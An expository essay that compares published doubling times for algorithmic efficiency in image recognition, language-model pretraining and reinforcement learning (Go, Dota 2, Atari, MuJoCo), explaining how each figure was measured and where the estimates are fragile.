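# Whether algorithmic progress in reinforcement learning resembles progress in supervised learning

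## What is being compared and how a doubling time is calculated

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the reduction over time in the computation or data needed to reach a fixed level of performance, excluding improvements in hardware. It can come from a new network design or a better training procedure. Researchers usually report its speed as a doubling time, the time it takes for efficiency to double, so that the same result needs half the computation or data.

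Published doubling times for algorithmic progress differ widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports 16 months for image classifiers trained by supervised learning and 25 days for a reinforcement learning agent that plays the video game Dota 2. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) reports 4 to 24 months for reinforcement learning agents on Atari games and simulated control tasks. The two kinds of learning may improve at different speeds, or the numbers may differ mostly because people measured different things over different periods. Deciding between these explanations has to start with the definitions.

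### Supervised learning, pretraining and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that pair an input with the right output, such as a photograph with the label "dog". Barto and Dietterich give the standard formal account in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*. Inputs x are drawn from a fixed probability distribution, and each has a correct output y. The system makes a guess h(x), and a loss function L(y, h(x)) measures how wrong the guess is, usually by the squared difference if the outputs are numerical. Training searches for the h with the lowest average loss.

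Language-model pretraining, the first and most computationally demanding stage in building a chatbot's underlying model, works in much the same way. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) therefore describes the procedure as "self-supervised" and quite similar to supervised learning. The two can be grouped together when measuring efficiency because in both, the data exist before training starts and training aims to reduce a prediction error.

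A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, without being given the correct actions. In the framework that Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent observes its environment, picks an action according to a policy, and collects a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed, and the goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The caller can tell from each reading how good the present spot is, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk.

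A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data by acting, so a chess program that never tries a certain opening gets no data on how well that opening works. The data also shift whenever the policy changes, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as a reason why training can be unstable. Barto and Dietterich point out that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement-learning task by treating low loss as high reward, but that no general method works in the other direction. Algorithmic progress in reinforcement learning can come from learning more from each piece of experience, as in supervised learning, and also from collecting more useful experience.

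Current language models go through both kinds of training. After pretraining, developers commonly apply reinforcement learning in a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. An efficiency estimate for pretraining does not cover post-training.

### What can fall, and what can rise

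The most common measure of algorithmic progress is the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Hernandez and Brown measured how much training compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

Work on reinforcement learning often counts samples rather than compute. A sample is one step of interaction with the environment, such as one frame of an Atari game. Dorner defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. Samples matter because robots are slow, fragile and expensive to run, although a simulated game can easily supply billions of frames. An algorithm can need fewer samples but more compute, for example if it uses a larger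 network or goes over each sample many times. The doubling time for sample efficiency could therefore be shorter or longer than the one for compute efficiency.

One can also fix the budget and measure how much performance rises. Leaderboards come close to this, although they often ignore the budget. But gains in performance are hard to interpret. Hernandez and Brown observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. The error rate falls about 500-fold in the first case and by less than half in the second. Dorner raises the same problem for games, where it is unclear whether twice the score means playing twice as well. By contrast, needing half as many samples to reach the same score has a clear meaning in any game.

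Dollar cost is a poor substitute for any of these measures because it also falls when chips get cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish how many operations a dollar buys, which depends on hardware, from how much performance those operations produce, which depends on algorithms. By their figures, the cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving roughly every six months. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and only this slower rate measures algorithmic progress.

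### Training compute and playing compute

Training compute is the computation used to make a game program, and playing compute is the computation the finished program uses to choose each move, typically by searching through possible continuations. Outside games, playing compute is usually called inference compute, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines as the compute used to run trained models. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart in a system such as AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself and searches before every move. The searches in those practice games count as training compute because they produce training data, and playing compute includes only the computation used after training has ended.

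Figures for chess engines measure playing compute, or how much less calculation per move a new engine needs to match an old one, while most of the other published figures measure training compute. Hernandez and Brown chose training because they cared more about which systems could be produced than about how much compute it took to run them. They also made a rough check on image classifiers and found that the compute needed to run them fell at a similar pace, with efficiency doubling times of 13 to 15 months, but they had very few data points.

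Training compute and playing compute can also substitute for each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He varied how many positions each agent could search per move, from 1 to 512. On a 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times more compute needed about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength, until the search was down to a single position.

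If an engine contains a trained network, counting only the compute it uses in play can make longer training look like rapid algorithmic progress. Such an engine could need one-fifteenth of the compute to play at the same strength because its developers trained the network ten times longer, without improving any algorithm. This ratio between training and playing compute comes from one small game, so it would be rash to use it to convert chess figures into training figures.

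### The formula

Once someone has an efficiency factor, meaning how many times less compute or data the newer method needs, the doubling time follows from

**doubling time = elapsed time / log₂(efficiency factor)**

The base-2 logarithm of the factor is the number of doublings. About 12 months after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same level in the board game Go with 8 times less training compute. Eight is 2 × 2 × 2, or three doublings, so the doubling time is about 12 / 3 = 4 months.

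For ImageNet, the factor is 44 between 2012 and 2019. Log₂(44) is about 5.46, and dividing 84 months by 5.46 gives a doubling time of 15.4 months, slightly less than the 16 that Hernandez and Brown report. Their abstract gives the period as seven years, but their results table lists it as six. Over 72 months, the same factor gives a doubling time of 13.2 months, about two months shorter.

Errors in the efficiency factor affect the doubling time less over a long record, because the calculation uses the factor's logarithm. Hernandez and Brown note that if AlexNet's developers had stopped training a little earlier, at almost the same accuracy, the factor would have been 30 rather than 44. That change would cut the factor by about a third but raise the doubling time over 84 months only from 15.4 months to 17.1. The same proportional cut to the Go factor would raise its doubling time from 4 months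 to 5, a larger proportional increase. A small factor and a short interval each make an estimate more fragile.

Using two endpoints is also the crudest way to calculate a doubling time. Dorner fitted an exponential curve to the best sample efficiency known at each publication date, so papers that set no record still counted as evidence that nothing had improved. Fitting only the record-setting papers tends to give shorter doubling times when the gains came early and then stopped. For example, if efficiency rises eightfold in one year and then stays flat for two, a correct calculation gives a doubling time of 4 months if it stops at the last record and 12 months if it covers all three years.

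Many authors quote a yearly factor instead, which is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months.

| Doubling time | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed a year later for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096× | 0.02% |
| 4 months | 8× | 12.5% |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 35% |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 40% |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 59% |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 71% |

The top row shows why it is risky to annualise a gain that took a few weeks. Economists also use the continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the doubling time in years. A doubling time of 8.4 months gives a continuous rate of 0.99 per year, which corresponds to a yearly factor of about 2.7, not 99% growth.

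### The curve behind the numbers

A graph of progress can put training compute on the horizontal axis, with each step to the right a tenfold increase, and performance on the vertical axis. An older method traces a rising line. A better method's line lies to the left of it, because the method reaches each level of performance with less compute. The new line is also higher at any given compute budget. Pilz and colleagues call the leftward shift the access effect, because more people can afford a given level of performance, and the upward shift the performance effect.

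In an invented example, an old method scores 60 with 10²⁰ FLOP and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A new method scores 60 with a fifth of that compute, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its line has the same slope. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method scores 67, which the old method would need 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach. Because the slopes are equal, the horizontal gap is a factor of five at every score. This factor, called the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times the older method's compute would have to grow to match the newer method. Converting the vertical gap of 7 points into this factor requires knowing the slope.

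*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for this. Researchers measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, then apply the improvement at the same C and measure again. They estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would have needed to reach the new, higher performance, and divide C′ by C. Often nobody has trained the old method with anything close to C′, so the estimate has to come from a scaling law, a fitted curve relating performance to compute.

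Historical studies use the same kind of curve differently. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), they usually attribute to algorithms whatever improvement the growth in training compute does not explain. This remainder also includes the effects of anything else that changed, notably better training data. An opinion piece in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI suggests that better data might account for most of the measured progress.

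The two lines need not be parallel. If the new method gained 12 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 10, its advantage would still be fivefold at 60 points. But at 10²⁰ FLOP it would score 68.4, and the old method would need 6.9 times as much compute to match that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, not as one number.

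Multiplying the efficiency gain by the compute used gives effective compute, the amount that the older method would have needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million times. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses yearly growth rates of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from algorithms. Their product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. At that rate effective compute doubles every 3.6 months, while algorithmic efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. Effective compute could keep growing through hardware and spending even if algorithms stopped improving, so its doubling time should never be used in place of the algorithmic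 one. Tadepalli instead uses the term to mean the compute that runs automated researchers multiplied by how much research each unit of it yields.

### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing progress in reinforcement learning and supervised learning requires measuring the same resource in both. The Atari figures are in frames, the ImageNet figures are in training operations, and the chess figures are in operations per move, so a doubling in one is not equivalent to a doubling in another.

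The performance targets must also be comparable. AlexNet's accuracy was seven years old when the most efficient network in the study matched it, and the field had moved on to harder targets. AlphaGo Zero's level of play was about a year old when AlphaZero reached it. A method that catches up with a recent record and one that reproduces an old result with little compute may be at quite different points on their efficiency curves.

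The period measured also affects the doubling time. Seven years of work by a whole research community includes stalls as well as breakthroughs, whereas two months at one company may include only a single successful rerun. Hernandez and Brown say their own Go and Dota 2 figures cover short spans, mostly reflect one research group, and belong to "a different regime" from the rates for image recognition and translation.

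## The measured rates in image recognition and language models

### Retraining old and new networks

The longest clean record of algorithmic progress in supervised learning comes from ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown took public versions of well-known image classifiers, trained most of them from scratch with nearly the same settings, and noted when each first matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, meaning that the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. They calculated training compute by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of epochs, or passes through that set.

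AlexNet trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, reached the same accuracy in 4 epochs and needed about half as many operations per image, which gives the 44-fold saving and the 16-month doubling time. Most of the gain therefore came from learning more from each image. Progress between the two networks was uneven. GoogLeNet cut the number of epochs elevenfold, but each epoch took 2.6 times as much compute, so the net saving was 4.3-fold. Two other newer networks, VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach its accuracy. Designers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, not to match an older network with less compute.

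Retraining lets researchers count the compute themselves, but small choices in the training recipe can greatly change the measured efficiency. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network, normally drops tenfold every 30 epochs, and many networks passed AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first drop. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often multiplied the measured efficiency by two to four, almost as much as the gain from GoogLeNet, with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

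They also tried a harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of ResNet-50. EfficientNet reached it with a tenth of the compute, and they report a doubling time of 17 months. Their table gives the period as four years, and a tenfold gain over four years implies a doubling time of about 14 months. Both figures are close to the AlexNet result, and the researchers were surprised that the rate depended so little on the target.

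Efficiency improved much faster in machine translation. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 system called Seq2Seq at English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. Training Seq2Seq took an estimated 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smaller Transformer matched it after 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 20% of its full training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸. It also needed 9 times less compute to match GNMT, a system only a year older than the Transformer. Efficiency therefore doubled every 6 months over the three years from Seq2Seq to the Transformer, and every 4 months over the one year from GNMT.

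The doubling time from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero was also four months, again over about one year, so a rate that fast is not unique to reinforcement learning. But each comparison covers only two systems, and the newer one was exceptionally good. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how fast translation or Go improved in an ordinary year.

Hernandez and Brown thought that their method understated overall progress. The method measures gains only after some system has first reached the target, so the 44-fold figure leaves out the gain from AlexNet itself. AlexNet was a large advance on earlier image classifiers, and matching it with those older methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute, but nobody ran that experiment.

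### Fitting a curve to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, retrained nothing. They extended an existing collection of 124 ImageNet models, estimated the training compute of each from its paper, and fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year. The compute part of the equation is

**C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)**

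where compute is relative to AlexNet's and ln is the natural logarithm. An S-shaped curve then converts C, together with a similar term for data, into accuracy. Each year adds 0.159 to C, the same as multiplying compute by about 2.8. The doubling time is ln(2) × 0.154 / 0.159, or about 8 months. After repeating the fit on resampled versions of the data, they report an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

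That interval includes 16 months, so the two vision results don't strictly conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the difference. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and easy targets make progress look slower. In their model, the doubling time is 7.7 months for a network whose first guess is right 60% of the time, and under a month at 88%. But AlexNet's first guess is right about 63% of the time, and at that accuracy the model's doubling time is still under 8 months, so the choice of target can't explain the gap by itself.

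Their other reason is that retrained networks run on modern software, which lets the old designs benefit from later improvements. This seems weak, because better software libraries mostly make operations run faster, which doesn't change the number of operations, and that number is what Hernandez and Brown measured. The samples also differ, because Erdil and Besiroglu left out retrained networks and any designed by automated search, which would exclude EfficientNet, the endpoint of the 44-fold result.

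A fitted model can use data from many more systems than a retraining study, but its estimate depends on the equation. Here, several quite different sets of coefficients fitted the data almost equally well, and 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets produced one of the alternative fits. The equation also assumes a constant rate of progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to show whether the rate was constant.

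Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They began with a scaling law for the loss L of a language model,

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

in which N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They then let each parameter and each piece of text count for more as the years pass. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two rates of improvement add up. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, for example, compute efficiency would double every 8.

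Ho and colleagues used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with losses on standard collections of text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by testing how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. The narrower interval converts to about the same yearly range, so both probably come from the same evidence.

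The interval has since widened after an update to the data, though the central estimate has not changed. Anson Ho, a lead author of the paper, lists the interval in a 2026 compilation for Epoch AI as 1.5 to 64 times a year, which is a doubling time of 2 to about 21 months.

This uncertainty arises partly because language models became larger and better designed at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The central estimate implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, yet nothing in the dataset directly shows a reduction of even 10,000-fold. The Transformer, the most important single change in the period, accounts for a factor of 7.2 in this analysis, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace had changed by fitting separate rates before and after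 each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the split at 2017 showed a marked speed-up, which they did not consider strong evidence of a general acceleration.

### When laboratories are not equally good

The equation for language models treats all models published on the same date as equally well designed. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are.

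Suppose one laboratory has excellent methods and trains on a modest amount of text, while a rival with poor methods needs ten times as much text to reach the same loss. Someone who sees only the amounts of text and the losses would conclude that extra text barely helps. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of a year divided by the effect of text, so underestimating the effect of text makes progress look too fast. If the laboratories with the best methods instead use the most text, the estimated effect of text includes part of the effect of their methods, and progress looks too slow.

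Whitfill roughly estimates how large the error could be. The exponent β, which measures the effect of data, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If the whole discrepancy came from this bias, Ho and colleagues would have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and a doubling time of 8.4 months would become more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the language models in their dataset.

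Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and publication dates, and they suggest a smaller error. When the true doubling time was about 18 months, the estimate was 9 months if better laboratories had a moderate tendency to use less data, and about 50 months if they had a moderate tendency to use more. These estimates depend on how much laboratories differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

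Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The published confidence intervals do not account for this criticism, because they describe only how much the answer would vary between samples if the equation were right. The criticism also applies to Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked from published models too. It applies much less to Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute each design needed rather than inferring it from the choices of different laboratories.

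### Estimates for models since 2023

Recent language models score near the maximum on older benchmarks, and older models score close to zero on new ones, so a single benchmark often can't compare them well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that have no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

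The next step relates capability to training compute:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

The slope k measures how much capability extra compute brings, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, the researchers used families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at several sizes. This partly answers Whitfill's objection, because algorithm quality is the same within a family. Only three families had enough data, and all were versions of Meta's Llama with four models each.

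The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a saving of about sixfold a year, or a doubling time of 4.6 months. Using the slope from Llama 2 alone gives fourfold a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1, meaning no progress, and 50. Following the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives a central estimate of ninefold. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which uses the same approach, also gives about sixfold a year and notes that some people argue for a much higher rate.

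Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, compared models from 2023 to 2025 using their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each of several score levels, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The slope of the line gives the rate of progress at that level. The median across levels is 16 times a year, a doubling time of 2.9 months. An average weighted by how much Scher trusted each level gives nearly 60 times a year, a doubling time of 2 months.

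This method needs no theory of how compute produces capability, but each line has very few points. The rate is 2 times a year at a score of 50 and 30,000 times a year at 45. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same level with far less estimated compute. A week of algorithmic progress cannot account for that difference. Scher found that the line stayed very steep without Grok 3, so this pair does not fully explain the high rate. In an even stranger example from Ho, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which is equivalent to a gain of more than 200 million times a year.

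This method is especially sensitive to errors in the compute figures because it always selects the models with the lowest estimates. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated progress at about 200× a year, mostly because the database listed the wrong compute for a couple of models.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. Shah still thought the numbers were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and partly because newer models use more compute when they answer.

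Two Alibaba models illustrate that second point. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model is more expensive to use because it writes much longer answers. Part of the measured saving may therefore be compute moved from training to use, as with Jones's Hex agents.

Scher also cautions that 16 to 60 times a year is the rate of catching up with what another model has already done. Catching up can be easier than going first, since a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Progress from new algorithms at the frontier is a different quantity and is harder to measure. Scher's overall guess for catching up is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

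In the 2026 compilation, Ho guesses a gain of 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The doubling time is then 3.6 months, within a range of about 2 to 12. Ho argues that different methods all give a gain of several times a year. As a check, Ho compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. It used about the same training compute but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which implies 2 to 5 times a year. Ho also finds a rate of 10 hard to reconcile with how the models have changed. It would mean a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs. Better training data and changes that save more compute at larger scales may explain much of the discrepancy.

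Later work in 2026 has not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, takes its estimates of 3 to 60 times a year from Ho and Scher. In October, Tadepalli pooled four estimates into a rate of about 2.5 times a year (range 1.5 to 7.5), which corresponds to a doubling time of 9 months (range 4 to 20). The main input was the falling cost of running models on a fixed set of science questions, and the other three estimates came from training.

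Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, remarks on how closely three estimates match: Epoch AI's 8 months, a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of 3 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from prices. The last is based on the cost of using models, so its agreement with a figure for pretraining only weakly supports either one.

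### The range to carry into a comparison

Converted to doubling times, the estimates fall into two groups.

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Doubling time (months) | Stated uncertainty (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, AlexNet level | 2012–2019 | 16 | None given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation | Up to 2017 | 4 to 6 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | From 2012 | 9 | 4 to 25 |
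| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language-model pretraining | 2012–2023 | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3, later 2 to 21 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, combined benchmarks | Recent models | 4.6 | 2 to no progress |
| Scher | Catching up with an existing capability | 2023–2025 | 2 to 2.9 | 1.6 to 12 (overall guess) |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 2026 guess | 3.6 | 2 to 12 |

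For supervised learning and pretraining over the long run, the central estimates are between 8 and 16 months. However, the data can only exclude values outside a range of 4 to 25 months, and even that range does not account for Whitfill's bias. The translation results show that progress on a single supervised task can be considerably faster for a few years.

The estimates of 2 to 5 months for recent models are a poor basis for the comparison, even though they are newer. Scher's design is the closest to the usual measurements in games, since both measure how few resources a later system needs to match an earlier score. But many of the models involved owe part of their scores to reinforcement learning in post-training, so comparing their rate of progress with that of game-playing agents would put reinforcement learning on both sides. The Go and Dota 2 results, and the Atari and simulated-control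 results that Dorner collected, also come from before 2022, a period that the estimates of 8 to 16 months fit better.

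## The measured rates in Go, Dota 2, Atari and simulated control

Two of the published rates for reinforcement learning, 4 months in Go and 25 days in Dota 2, measure training compute. Each is based on just two systems from one company. The rates for Atari and simulated control draw on more than forty algorithms from many research groups, but they measure frames of experience instead of compute.

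### AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

To find the saving between DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, Hernandez and Brown started from an earlier OpenAI estimate that AlphaZero's whole training run took 4.4 times less compute. They then allowed for the fact that AlphaZero had trained for longer than the comparison required. It drew level with AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. If every step costs the same, the efficiency factor is

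**4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 7.9**

They round this to 8, which over about a year gives the 4-month doubling time. Comparing the two full runs without adjusting for steps would give 5.6 months.

Fast progress in one year doesn't imply fast progress over a decade. Hernandez and Brown point out that a further threefold gain over the next five years would keep Go ahead of image recognition. The total would be a 24-fold gain in six years, or a doubling time of 15.7 months, almost the same as the 16 months they found for ImageNet.

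They lacked the information to compare AlphaGo Zero with the 2016 version of AlphaGo, so they could not extend the record further back. The largest compute savings may well have come in that earlier period. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early Atari agent, to play Go at AlphaGo's level could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute.

### OpenAI Five and its rerun

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, usually over about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five trained on it from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 and beat the reigning world champions on 13 April. During training, the game's publisher released new versions, and OpenAI kept changing the network and its inputs. To avoid starting again each time, OpenAI transferred the trained network to the new design, a procedure it called surgery and used more than twenty times. It then trained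 a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final game version, network and training setup.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put OpenAI Five's training compute at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days when it beat the champions, and Rerun's at 150 ± 5. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's computation at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) OpenAI Five therefore used 5.1 times as much compute as Rerun, with a range of about 4.6 to 5.7 given the stated errors. OpenAI's account of the match gives a round figure of 800 for OpenAI Five, which is between the 770 at the match and the 820 when the team switched the agent off nine days later.

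The dates are a bigger problem than the compute. Rerun began on 18 May 2019, but the Dota 2 paper gives its end date as 12 June in the main text and 12 July in an appendix. Hernandez and Brown place Rerun's success two months after the match, which fits the June date. OpenAI's web summary of their study gives three months, which fits July. The July date is probably right, because the Dota 2 paper also gives Rerun's duration as two months, and 12 June is only 25 days after 18 May. Counting 90 days from the match instead of 60 lengthens the doubling time from 25 days to 38.

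The match is also a debatable starting point, because Rerun used what the team had learned over ten months of work, not just in the weeks after April. Measured between the starts of the two training runs, the gap is ten and a half months and the doubling time is about 4.5 months. This measure is also flawed, because OpenAI Five's design kept changing after its training began. But with the same efficiency factor, the choice of dates moves the estimated doubling time from under a month to over four months.

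Much of the fivefold reduction in compute may not be algorithmic progress. OpenAI Five used compute to learn versions of the game that later disappeared, and Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that this accounts for part of the difference, though how much is hard to determine. Surgery also seems to have held OpenAI Five back, because its performance levelled off below Rerun's. On the other hand, Rerun finished well above the target, winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so it must have matched its predecessor with less than 150 petaflop/s-days.

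The compute figures also cover only the updates to the network, which made up roughly 30% of the training cost in dollars. They exclude running the practice games and the network that played them, which made up about 60%. Berner and colleagues warn that OpenAI Five's total also excludes compute used before the project's last full restart.

The Dota 2 figure therefore reflects the extra compute used when a system is developed during training more than it reflects the rate of algorithmic progress. The Go figure is a cleaner measurement, but it comes from comparing a single system with its successor.

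### How Dorner measured sample efficiency

Dorner ran no experiments and worked from training curves, the graphs in which researchers plot an agent's score against the amount of experience it has had. The method has four steps:

1. Collect papers that report results on a benchmark. Dorner searched the most relevant papers citing each benchmark, then followed the results quoted in those papers until no new ones turned up.
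2. Choose a target, such as the score of a well-known older agent.
3. Read off each curve the number of frames at which the agent first reaches the target.
4. Take the lowest number achieved by each publication date and fit an exponential to those values.

For Atari, the target is a median human-normalized score over 57 games. On this scale, random play is 0% and the average score of a professional game tester after about two hours of practice is 100%. Dorner used the median because a few games with very high scores often dominate the mean, but the median ignores progress on the hardest games.

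DQN, the deep Q-network, learns to predict how much future reward each joystick action will bring, and then usually picks the action with the highest prediction. The 2015 version, which Dorner used as a baseline, trained on 200 million frames per game. Over the following years, the number of frames needed to match its median score halved every 11 months. For the harder targets set by three of its successors, the halving time was 10 months for Double DQN, 15 for Dueling DQN and 18 for C51, a 2017 agent that predicts a whole probability distribution of future rewards instead of an average.

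The 11-month figure is fairly robust, ranging from 8.2 to 12.2 months depending on how Dorner fitted the curve. The 18-month figure is not robust at all. Alternative fits give anything from 1.2 to 42.6 months, because the record at C51's level changed only once in three years. A fit to the record-setting papers alone reflects one quick improvement, while a fit that continues to August 2020 also includes the long stall that followed.

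Progress had stalled earlier, in 2016, when more than a year and a half of work brought only marginal gains. Predicting distributions of rewards then led to a series of improvements in 2017 and 2018. The doubling time of 10 to 18 months is an average over these slow and fast periods.

Reading old graphs also introduces errors. Scores fluctuate during training, so an agent's first crossing of a target may be luck. The curves rarely reached the maximum scores reported in the papers, and this gap was the second largest for DQN. An artificially low DQN target makes later agents look more efficient than they were. But Dorner also found no usable training curve for MuZero, a DeepMind agent from 2019 whose median score after 200 million frames was 731%. Including it might have shortened the doubling times.

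### Simulated robots

Dorner's other tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls a jointed body, for example by making a two-legged "cheetah" run. In the state-based version, the agent receives the simulator's description of the body. Across five tasks with two target scores each, the doubling times range from 5 to 24 months and average 11 months.

The doubling time depends heavily on the task and the target score. The 24-month figure comes from Hopper, a one-legged body that has to move forward, with a target of 1,000 points. Raising the target to 3,000 points on the same task cuts the doubling time to 8 months. The benchmark also changed. Results up to 2018 use one version of the simulated tasks, and later ones use either a second version or one that the papers don't specify, so equal scores may not mean equal performance.

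In the pixel-based version, where the agent works from images, the doubling times are much shorter and more uniform, ranging from 4 to 9 months with an average of 5. Ten of the twelve combinations of task and target fall between 3.7 and 4.5 months, and only the two harder targets for the running cheetah have longer doubling times.

There are good reasons to doubt that this is the normal speed of reinforcement learning. The benchmark dates from 2018, so the record covers less than three years and starts with a weak agent. Many of the later papers aimed specifically to reduce the number of samples. There was also obvious room for improvement, since agents that saw the simulator's description already learned from far fewer samples than agents that saw images. Several of the best methods trained the network on an extra task, such as reconstructing the image, so that it would quickly learn its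 own compact description.

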